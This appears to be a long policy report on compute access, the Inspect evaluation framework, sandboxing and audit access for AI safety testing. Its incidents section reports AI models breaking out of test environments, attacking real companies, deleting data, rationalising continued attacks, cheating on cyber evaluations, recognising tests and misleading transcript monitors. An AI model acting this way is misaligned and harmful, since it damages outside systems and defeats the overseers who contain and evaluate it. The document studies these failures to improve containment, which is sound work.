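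| AIRR Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months (about $25,000) | UKRI |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours (about $50,000) | University of Bristol |
| AIRR AI for Science | National science missions | Up to 1 million GPU-hours (about $2.5 million) | University of Bristol |
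| NAIRR start-up | US researchers, nonprofits, agencies, some small companies | Capped use for about three months | Granted |
| NAIRR research project | Same as above | An agreed allocation for about 12 months | Granted |

Even the smallest AIRR award is useful for safety work. It would provide almost 15 times the computing used for LPS-Bench, or enough to host a trillion-parameter model on 16 chips for 26 days. It would not cover a large set of agent tests on closed models, because researchers can't use GPU-hours to pay API fees.

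### Are public clusters too small, and do they age too fast?

Isambard-AI is the UK's most powerful public machine, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses roughly 300 times as much computing power. Public machines also fall behind quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI dropped from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Dawn was a national resource only briefly. In July 2024 it was still open only to early users, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, and by October 2026 Gateway applicants could no longer request it.

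Replacing all the GH200 chips in Isambard-AI would cost about £136 million at their current value of about £25,000 each. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, partly with a £750 million supercomputer described in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. But the Technopolis forecast implies that demand will grow about thirtyfold by 2031. If that is even roughly right, AIRR will meet a smaller share of demand after the expansion than it does today.

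Much safety research can start on small models, so it doesn't require as many chips as the companies have. A public cluster runs these models just as well after it falls in the world rankings. The data-poisoning study shows that work on a public machine can produce results that matter to the companies. However, public clusters are too small to repeat a frontier company's largest training runs to check its claims.

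A machine can also serve more researchers if they share the models running on it. The Bristol team is preparing a service that would run AI models on Isambard-AI and let many people send requests to them. A safety group could then test a large open-weight model without reserving 16 chips that sit idle between experiments.

### Are skills scarcer than chips?

Free computing power only helps teams that can use it. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a UK call, asked applicants for some evidence that they were held back by a lack of compute, not expertise. Granted argues that the main obstacle with NAIRR was that researchers at smaller universities did not know where to apply or whom to ask when a job failed, rather than a shortage of chips. The new operations center's tasks, which include a portal, training and user support, fit that diagnosis.

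More experienced users of NAIRR describe it differently. Preston Smith, who directs Purdue University's advanced computing centre, distinguishes experienced users from scientists just starting to apply AI. The two groups need different help, but Sourwine, a reporter for the Center for Digital Education, writes that a shortage of GPUs limits both. In the UK, oversubscribed calls for applications also suggest that many people believe they could use more computing power.

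Good design can lower the skill required. In ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, says his team built the machine so that people who already use commercial cloud services can move their code across with few changes. The centre has about 35 staff, and CAIS also has a support team. They help researchers run jobs, but researchers still have to know how to design a test that measures the right thing.

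### Could free compute speed up AI instead?

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work also makes models more capable. Public computing programmes that aren't specific to safety often aim to improve capabilities. The first topic UKRI suggests for Gateway projects is more accurate, faster and more efficient algorithms. One start-up backed by the UK's Sovereign AI fund has used Isambard-AI to work on generating tokens faster and more cheaply, which would help both safety testers and AI developers.

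CAIS tries to prevent this by restricting the scope of projects. It excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on typical tasks, and work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. Without the second exclusion, a developer could present almost any improvement as a safety gain on the grounds that better models make fewer mistakes. Anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved purpose faces suspension.

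The rule has limits because staff judge a proposal before anyone knows the results, and some results are also useful for purposes other than safety. One project on the CAIS list produced a dataset of flawed source code and studied how well AI can detect the flaws, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders. Another found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, a weakness developers have reason to fix. The rule also doesn't control how a team uses the money it saves, so a lab that gets free chips for its safety project can spend more of its own budget on capabilities.

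A cluster with a few thousand chips adds almost nothing to the computing power already available for building stronger models. A more efficient training method discovered on that cluster could do more harm, because a company could apply it across more than a million chips.

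## Which tools do evaluators share, and how does a test run on them?

Researchers who get computing time still need software to give a model its tasks, contain what it does and score the results. Many evaluators use Inspect, a framework that AISI released free of charge in 2024. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Academics who study the internals of large open-weight models can share a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

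### An agent test, step by step

The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* framework includes a test of hacking skill that takes fewer than 30 lines of code, not counting the challenges themselves. In this capture-the-flag test, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, somewhere on a computer.

The dataset is a list of challenges, called samples. Each has an input (the instructions for the agent) and a target (the correct flag), and can include files to put on the computer that the agent will search.

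The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. For a simple quiz, it can be a single request to the model. In this test, it is a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, requests an action, reads the result and continues until it submits a flag. The test allows three submissions and 30 messages per challenge. Both limits affect the score. For example, a model that guesses wrong twice can still pass.

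The tools are the actions the agent can take, in this case running shell commands and Python code. A language model only produces text, so it writes a request to run a command. Inspect then sends the command to the sandbox and returns the output to the model.

Inspect starts a new sandbox for every sample, so one attempt can't interfere with another. The sandbox is usually a Docker container, a group of processes that has its own files but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Inspect runs outside the container and sends commands into it, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the software testing it. The model also runs elsewhere, so the container needs no internet connection to reach it.

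Containers have no network access under Inspect's default configuration. But AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that an evaluator's own configuration file completely replaces the default, and Docker normally allows outgoing internet connections. A team that writes a file just to limit memory will therefore give the agent internet access if it forgets the line that disables networking. A tool's code also runs outside the container unless the tool's author deliberately sends the work into it, so a web search tool works even when the container is offline.

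The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. This check is objective and takes little computation, but it doesn't show how the agent found the flag. For open-ended answers, Inspect can use a language model as the grader. By default, the model under test grades its own answers. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, which sets out AISI's rules for new tests, advises using model graders only to compare an answer with a known correct one. It discourages asking a model for a numerical rating, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

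### What a reader of the log can check

Inspect writes a log for every run. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the task, model, solver, settings, token use and overall results, along with each sample's input, output, target and score. A run that crashed also leaves a log, so the reader should check the status first. The transcript of an attempt can show whether a tool failed, the model refused, or the model ran out of messages while still making progress. It can also show whether the model found the flag by solving the challenge or by a shortcut. Another team can export the settings from the log and repeat the run with them.

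Evaluators sometimes need to correct a score, for example after finding a bug in the grader. Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and records who changed it and why. This helps with honest mistakes but offers little protection against deliberate tampering, since users can also change a log directly and save it, as the documentation explains. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model provider only for errors and the first few calls, so evaluators who want a complete record must turn on full logging before the run. Even a complete record can't prove which model the provider ran under a given name.

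Reading the logs takes a lot of work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI study, collected 6,390 attempts by running nine models ten times on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. AISI usually reports the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in a set number of tries. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on a task has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, so this measure shows what a model can do but gives little information about how reliable it is. It also doesn't show whether the model took disruptive actions or misreported its progress, or whether software bugs affected the result.

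AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A scorer that checks only for the flag could count some of that cheating as skill. AISI has therefore released tools for searching transcripts, including Inspect Scout and Transect. Other organisations can build such tools because Inspect's log format is public. For example, the research organisation Transluce has written software that imports Inspect logs into its analysis program, Docent.

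### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

Inspect covers only part of what a testing organisation needs. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of its system in five layers.

| Layer | Problem | AISI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Other teams can't repeat or compare tests that each team writes in its own way | Inspect, with one format for tasks, scores and logs |
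| Isolate | Agents run code that nobody has checked | Sandboxes whose strength depends on the risk |
| Connect | Many researchers use many model providers, and someone has to track the calls and the bills | A shared connection that records calls and controls costs |
| Run | Researchers need a machine, data, computing power and a way to put a finished application into use | One research platform |
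| Scale | The largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary servers | Hosting on a supercomputer |

For the Isolate layer, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates three kinds of restriction. Tooling isolation limits what the agent can ask for, host isolation stops it from taking over the machine the sandbox runs on, and network isolation controls what it can reach. A multiple-choice test needs little isolation of any kind, while a test of whether an agent can break out of its sandbox needs strong host isolation.

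The toolkit supports three systems. Docker is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages large numbers of containers and can simulate more complex environments. Proxmox runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and AISI recommends it for high-risk tests. Giving the agent a restricted user account is not enough, because a capable model may gain full control of its container.

Small teams can rent sandboxes instead. With Meridian Labs' free software package *Inspect Sandboxes*, Inspect runs on the evaluator's computer while each sample runs in a commercial cloud service. But the same test can have different protections on different systems. METR's platform, Hawk, normally gives an agent internet access only if the task specifies it, whereas Docker gives access unless the configuration file turns it off. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* tells users to check the isolation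 of each provider before relying on it.

The Connect layer matters more as tests get longer. A single agent evaluation can cost thousands of dollars, so one mistake in a script can use up a team's budget, and an organisation with dozens of researchers needs to know who sent what to which model. The Scale layer is the hardest to copy, because a university that follows AISI's instructions for hosting a trillion-parameter model still needs the chips. The Playbook links to open-source code where it exists, but elsewhere it only describes good practice, which other teams would have to implement themselves.

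### Who uses Inspect

METR built Hawk on Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code. Apollo Research now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, citing features "which would take us months to build ourselves." AISI has helped the US government's CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools. More than 240 people have contributed to the main code. These facts come mostly from AISI's own announcements, and they don't show what share of the world's safety testing runs on Inspect.

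Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, has grown from dozens of tests at its launch in November 2024 to more than 200. They cover coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and agent tasks. A user can run each test with a single command on models from more than 20 providers or on a locally stored model. Inspect can also run commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so evaluators can test the product that customers use as well as the underlying model.

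### Studying a model that is too large to host

Inspect mostly treats a model as something that receives text and returns text. Research on activations needs white-box access, which takes many chips for the largest open-weight models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argues that most academics cannot in practice use models above about 100 billion parameters, even though anyone can download them. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that most research on activations uses small models because of the cost of computing.

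NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared chips and lets researchers run experiments on them remotely. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and Northeastern University developed it with the Delta supercomputer centre in Illinois. Registration is free. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a Python library that works as follows:

1. The researcher writes code on an ordinary computer, using a stand-in that has the model's structure but not its weights.
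2. NNsight turns the code into a plan that specifies what to read or change, and at which point in the model.
3. NDIF runs the prompt through its loaded copy of the model and carries out the researcher's steps when the computation reaches those points.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, internally separates true statements from false ones. The researcher could send the model 1,000 statements, half of them false, and download the activations at the last token of each from one of the middle layers. The activations for each statement are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number, which makes about 33 megabytes in total. The researcher could then train a probe on this data with a laptop. Holding the model's 810 gigabytes of weights would take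 at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A successful probe would show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher could send a second request that changes the activations at the same layer and see whether the model's answers change. NNsight supports such changes and can also return gradients, which measure how much a small change at one point would affect the output.

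NDIF's main limitation is the choice of models. The examples on its home page are Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in July 2024 and January 2025. Findings about them may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Researchers who want to save every layer still face very large downloads. All users depend on a shared service being available and have to send their prompts to an outside host, which may rule out some sensitive tests. Bau proposes using the same design for closed models, but that requires the developers' agreement.

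### What the maintainers of Inspect Evals found

Most tests in Inspect Evals began as research papers, and someone had to rewrite them for Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of this work, when the collection had just over 70 tests. Volunteers did much of the rewriting in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for review. They then worked in pairs and checked each other's code on part of the data.

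The maintainers also checked whether each new version reproduced the original paper's results. They ran a leading model on some of the questions and investigated any score more than 5 percent away from the published one. Such gaps were fairly common, because papers often left out details such as the exact model endpoint or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Some of the original code also had bugs. After each update, the maintainers had to repeat the manual tests.

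Contributors ran the full dataset when they could afford it and otherwise used a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10 to 20 percent of the questions. These samples are often too small for the 5 percent check. With 100 questions and a true score of 50 percent, chance alone can move the result by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 questions. The check can therefore fail a faithful copy or pass a faulty one.

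Agent tests are harder to verify because they have fewer tasks and a model may fail all of them. When that happens, contributors read the logs to check that a broken tool wasn't the cause. AISI's standard similarly requires a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one sample. Without that log, a score of zero could mean either that the model is harmless or that the task is impossible.

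Abbas and colleagues also criticise the common habit of running a test once and comparing average scores. Suppose that model A answers 70 percent of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 65 percent. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.29² + 2.38²) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so B could be the better model. But because both models answered the same questions, researchers can use a paired analysis. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the score differences on each question, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If A alone was right on 30 questions and B alone on 10, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1, which supports the conclusion that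 A is better on this test. Other researchers need the score for each question to do this calculation. Inspect's logs contain these scores, but most leaderboards omit them.

Repeating each question also helps, but only up to a point. To decide how many repeats to use, the maintainers run 100 questions ten times each and measure how much the answers to a single question vary and how much average scores differ between questions. If the variance is 0.05 within a question and 0.15 between questions, a single run leaves a lot of noise from the model's randomness. Five repeats reduce the within-question variance to 0.01, and further repeats add little. Reducing the remaining uncertainty takes more questions.

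### How much the settings change the score

Evaluators who share a framework but choose different settings get scores that aren't comparable. The best evidence comes from tests of the token limit. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on two sets of software engineering tasks. About 8 percent of AISI's own short cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. With a limit below 30 million, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

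The token limit also affects comparisons between models and estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores at different limits. If a run stops while performance is still rising, its score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

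There is less direct evidence about the framework's effect on results. A clean comparison would run the same model on the same tasks, with the same settings, in two frameworks. The nearest equivalent is the reproduction check for Inspect Evals, but a gap between the reproduced and published results could also come from missing details in the paper or from a small sample. Inspect makes it easy to study the agent software separately, since a user can replace the solver without changing the task.

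It is also hard to say which settings are fair. Prompts and agent software can strongly affect performance, and the best choice differs from model to model. Abbas and colleagues use the same plain prompts for every model, which is consistent but may suit some models better than others. Plain prompts could also lead safety testers to underestimate what a determined attacker would get out of a model.

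### What evaluators gain and risk by sharing tools

Public trackers publish the results of running many models through the same tests, so readers can compare the models without paying for any tests themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, does this for agents.

Sharing the logs as well as the scores would save more work. Abbas and colleagues want a shared database of trusted evaluation logs, because organisations now waste computing power reproducing each other's results. With the logs, other researchers could check for broken tools, apply a different scorer or do a paired comparison, all without running the model again.

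The main technical risk is that many teams will share the same bug. Inspect's release notes from 2026 list many repairs. One fixed a fault in which the step that approves an agent's action could check different details from those the tool later received. Another fixed a log conversion that could drop some of the combined scores. If teams had written their own software, they would have made different mistakes, and conflicting results might have exposed them. But a widely used public tool has more people looking for faults, and one repair helps everyone. It makes sense to use the common framework for routine work and to repeat the most important results with independent code.

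Updates can also change a test unintentionally. Inspect's default container uses a software image that its publisher can replace without changing the name. Evaluators who want to repeat a test exactly must specify a fixed version and then install security updates themselves.

Inspect Evals also depends on a small group of people and funders. In 2025, AISI paid for its development and upkeep, while Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, or lead the field to neglect abilities that the collection doesn't measure. Because the code is public, anyone could continue the work if the funding ended, but tests soon stop working without maintenance as model APIs and other software change.

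Developers might also train their models on public tests. AISI asks authors to include a unique string of characters, called a canary, in each new test. If that string turns up in a model's training data, the test was probably there too. This helps detect accidental copying, but a developer who wanted to train on the test could delete the string. Private questions give better protection, although Abbas and colleagues found no standard way for outsiders to run them without risking a leak. Evaluators can still share the framework while keeping the questions secret. AISI does this by moving the tests it accepts under its standard into a private collection.

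A model can recognise a test environment even if the questions are secret. If many evaluators use the same default tools, instructions and containers, a model may learn what a test looks like and behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures. Evaluators can search Inspect's transcripts for signs that a model has detected a possible test, but this only works if the model's written output mentions it.

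## What happens when a test environment fails?

A faulty test environment can let a model act on real computers or give evaluators a wrong result. Both happened in 2026. Some failures came from ordinary mistakes in network setup, but in at least one case the models got past controls meant to contain them.

### Four tests with an open connection

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. Each prompt gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to find, and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

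The same outside partner had built all four tests. TechSpot attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding and quotes Anthropic's phrase "failure of operational security". The models ran without the protections against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to released versions. Evaluators normally remove these protections because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

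| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped once it recognised that the systems were real |
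| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. It disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and then considered them closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company assumed they believed it. By September it thought this interpretation had been too generous.

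The main evidence came from experiments in which researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and altered what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the model pursued the task recklessly.

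Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own the first time but kept going in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended. That is probably right, but the network fault doesn't explain why the attacks went on for so long. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for someone to notice.

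Anthropic also took months to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs that had caused harm, about one in 23,500. The search missed a group of transcripts, and staff found an incident from January only in August, while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

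However, a model that reviews transcripts can be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

### When the controls are in place

OpenAI's case is more worrying for anyone who hopes careful configuration will solve the problem. On 21 July, the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, although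 nobody had instructed them to target the company.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the breach showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Anthropic's four cases don't support a conclusion that strong, because those models never had to defeat the isolation.

Other developers had similar incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has revealed that a model got into a real organisation during an evaluation. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

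In another incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some tests need a live connection, for example to find out how a model uses current information. In those tests, evaluators have to limit what the model can do online and watch it while it works.

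### A head start in the UK's hardest cyber test

A fault in Zero Energy, a company network simulated by the AI Security Institute (AISI), harmed nobody but changed what the test results meant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The models were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, with no login credentials. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration let them reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines.

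Security specialists call such a starting point "assumed compromise", as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. It is a legitimate way to test a network, since real attackers often get a first foothold through a stolen password or a careless employee. The result is still strong evidence of what these models can do with a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra probably doesn't cover all the work of a complete attack.

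The error matters more for OpenAI's own risk rating than for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if its test environment had the same misconfiguration as its successors', the improvement from one model to the next is real. But AISI says the result supports rating the Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, and the misconfiguration made the beginning easier.

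AISI had also made the network easier to attack in ways it knew about. Zorz lists several, including security updates that dated from before September 2026 and a Windows protection for credentials that AISI switched off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines. No security staff were watching for intruders. But better agent software or a larger budget might have improved the models' performance, and AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Because the models had a head start, that description safely applies only to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

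The lack of a planted route may also have made the mistake harder to spot. An agent that wins an ordinary test by an unexpected route stands out, but Zero Energy had no expected route. Someone had to work out from the records whether the models had found a real weakness or a mistake by the builders.

The next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Repeating the runs would be cheap, since the successful ones cost less than $7,000 in total, but AISI would again need OpenAI to provide the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The internet connection was off throughout, so a mistake in one part of the setup could spoil the result without putting outsiders at risk.

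### How to stop a run that has gone wrong

OpenAI had a second failure on 20 September, this time during training. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

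OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it described its new measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company's strongest models continually test the containment so staff can find a gap before a model in training uses it. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

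OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that central system, which connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research machines, including jobs for training, evaluation and data processing. The system is designed to keep working when other systems fail. It is also designed to fail safe, meaning that it stops the models if it fails itself. This addresses the weakness of the September stop, which left the agent running when it didn't work.

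The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene. If the employee who acknowledged the September alert had been able to order such a halt at once, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done. Stopping Mythos 5 after it published its package would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that installed it.

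No single measure would have prevented all of these incidents. Before each run, the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the run could be cancelled if it connects. This check would probably have caught the open connections in Anthropic's four cases, but not the July breach at OpenAI, where the models defeated existing controls. To stop a breach like that, evaluators need several barriers and someone monitoring those barriers.

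Such protection is expensive, so it makes sense to match it to the risk, as AISI's sandboxing toolkit does. A strong model with its cyber safeguards removed needs isolation that has already withstood attacks by an equally strong model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

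Evaluators can also avoid using real systems. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the computers and people that an agent deals with. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, but the attacks harmed nobody because its commands never reached a real machine.

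The drawback of a simulated environment is that it is less realistic. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real network.

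### Can small evaluators contain strong models?

OpenAI and AISI both made serious mistakes despite having far more staff than most auditors, so a small organisation should expect to make them too. The case of the partner that built Anthropic's tests shows that outside evaluators can already cause real harm by accident. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is reasonable, but strict requirements could exclude small auditors from the tests where independent checking matters most.

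Staffing may be a harder requirement to meet than computing power. eWeek puts the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring at 20 percent, which would add $360 to the $1,800 agent evaluation from an earlier section. Staff cost much more, because a 34-hour test needs someone able to respond overnight, and keeping one person on duty around the clock all week takes more than four full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

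An evaluator without those people can leave the model's safeguards on. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which detect and block hacking, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But the test would then measure the model with its safeguards, which may be much less capable than the model without them. Full simulation is the better choice for studying whether a model oversteps its instructions, but it is less useful for measuring whether an attack would work.

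Small evaluators could share a secure facility for tests that need both a strong unprotected model and real software. The facility could spread the cost of night staff across many users and employ specialists to try to break its isolation. One well-tested network is also likely to be safer than dozens configured separately by small teams.

One mistake at a shared facility would affect everyone who uses it. Anthropic's incidents are a small example, since tests from a single partner led four models to attack real systems over several months. A shared facility would also attract attackers, because it would hold unpublished tests and connections to unprotected models. If it had to close after an incident, all of its users would lose time. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, nearly three times as long as AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

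These risks are a reason to have at least two facilities, configured by different teams, and to use them only for the most dangerous tests. Each facility would need its own way to halt a test, as well as a link to the developer's. When a model runs on the developer's machines but acts in someone else's sandbox, the developer can stop the model from issuing new commands, but any program it has already started will keep running until the facility shuts down the sandbox.

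## How can an auditor examine a model without holding a copy of it?

In an audit of a closed model, both the developer and the auditor have secrets. The developer wants to protect the weights, which a thief could copy and run, and trade secrets such as the architecture and training method. The auditor wants to keep its test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them. It may also want to withhold early findings so the developer can't fix individual examples before the test ends.

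Testing through an API protects only the developer, because the weights stay on its machines but the auditor has to send every question there. When AISI runs one of its private tests on a closed model this way, the test stays private only if the developer doesn't keep or use the questions.

Many providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they don't store customers' requests. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers, including safety auditors with private benchmarks, have no evidence that the software works this way. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests sent on zero-retention terms. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then stopped treating 125 endpoints as zero-retention. These events show that a contract alone is weak protection, though they are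 not evidence that a frontier developer has misused an auditor's questions.

Structured access is any arrangement that lets outsiders study a model in agreed ways without receiving a copy. These arrangements differ in how much of the model the auditor can see, and only some also protect the auditor's secrets.

### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. The paper comes from a task force at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The task force consulted 39 experts and had support from Google. Level 1 is black-box access with basic documentation. Level 2 is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. Level 3 is full white-box access, together with the training data and the company's own development records. The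 table pairs each kind of access with a question it could help an auditor answer.

| What the auditor can use | A question it could help answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model give usable help with a dangerous request? | 1 |
| Token probabilities | How close did the model come to complying when it refused? | 2 |
| Activations | Does the model internally register that it is in a test, even when it doesn't write so? | 2 for a selection, 3 for all |
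| Fine-tuning | Could an attacker train away the refusals? | 2 |
| Training data | Did the model see the test questions in training? | 3 |
| Internal documents | Did the company's own tests find a danger that it left out of its public report? | 2 for some results, 3 for the full record |

Even slightly more access, such as seeing a model's probabilities as well as its outputs, can save an auditor a lot of work. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a harmful answer opens with five tokens, each with a 20 percent chance of following the ones before it. The chance of that opening is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. An auditor who sees only outputs needs about 9,400 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing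 it at least once. With access to the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of that opening in a single pass through the model, but only for wordings the auditor thinks to try.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 conference paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and observing its outputs. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the case, auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions shape which ones they choose. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, tests without that phrase will not reveal the problem.

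Auditors can also misjudge why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a model refuses every question about a certain poison. The refusals could come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the poison's name. The two look the same from outside, but a misspelling might get past the filter. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have both white-box access and "outside-the-box" information, such as how the company trained the model and what its own tests found.

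The companies' main reply concerns security. Outsiders with deep access could steal the model or tamper with it, and state-backed hackers could target the auditor instead of the better-defended developer. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
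- access that persists after it should have ended

Companies can also argue that their own staff already test the system in depth and can see more of it than an outside auditor can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to this internal work.

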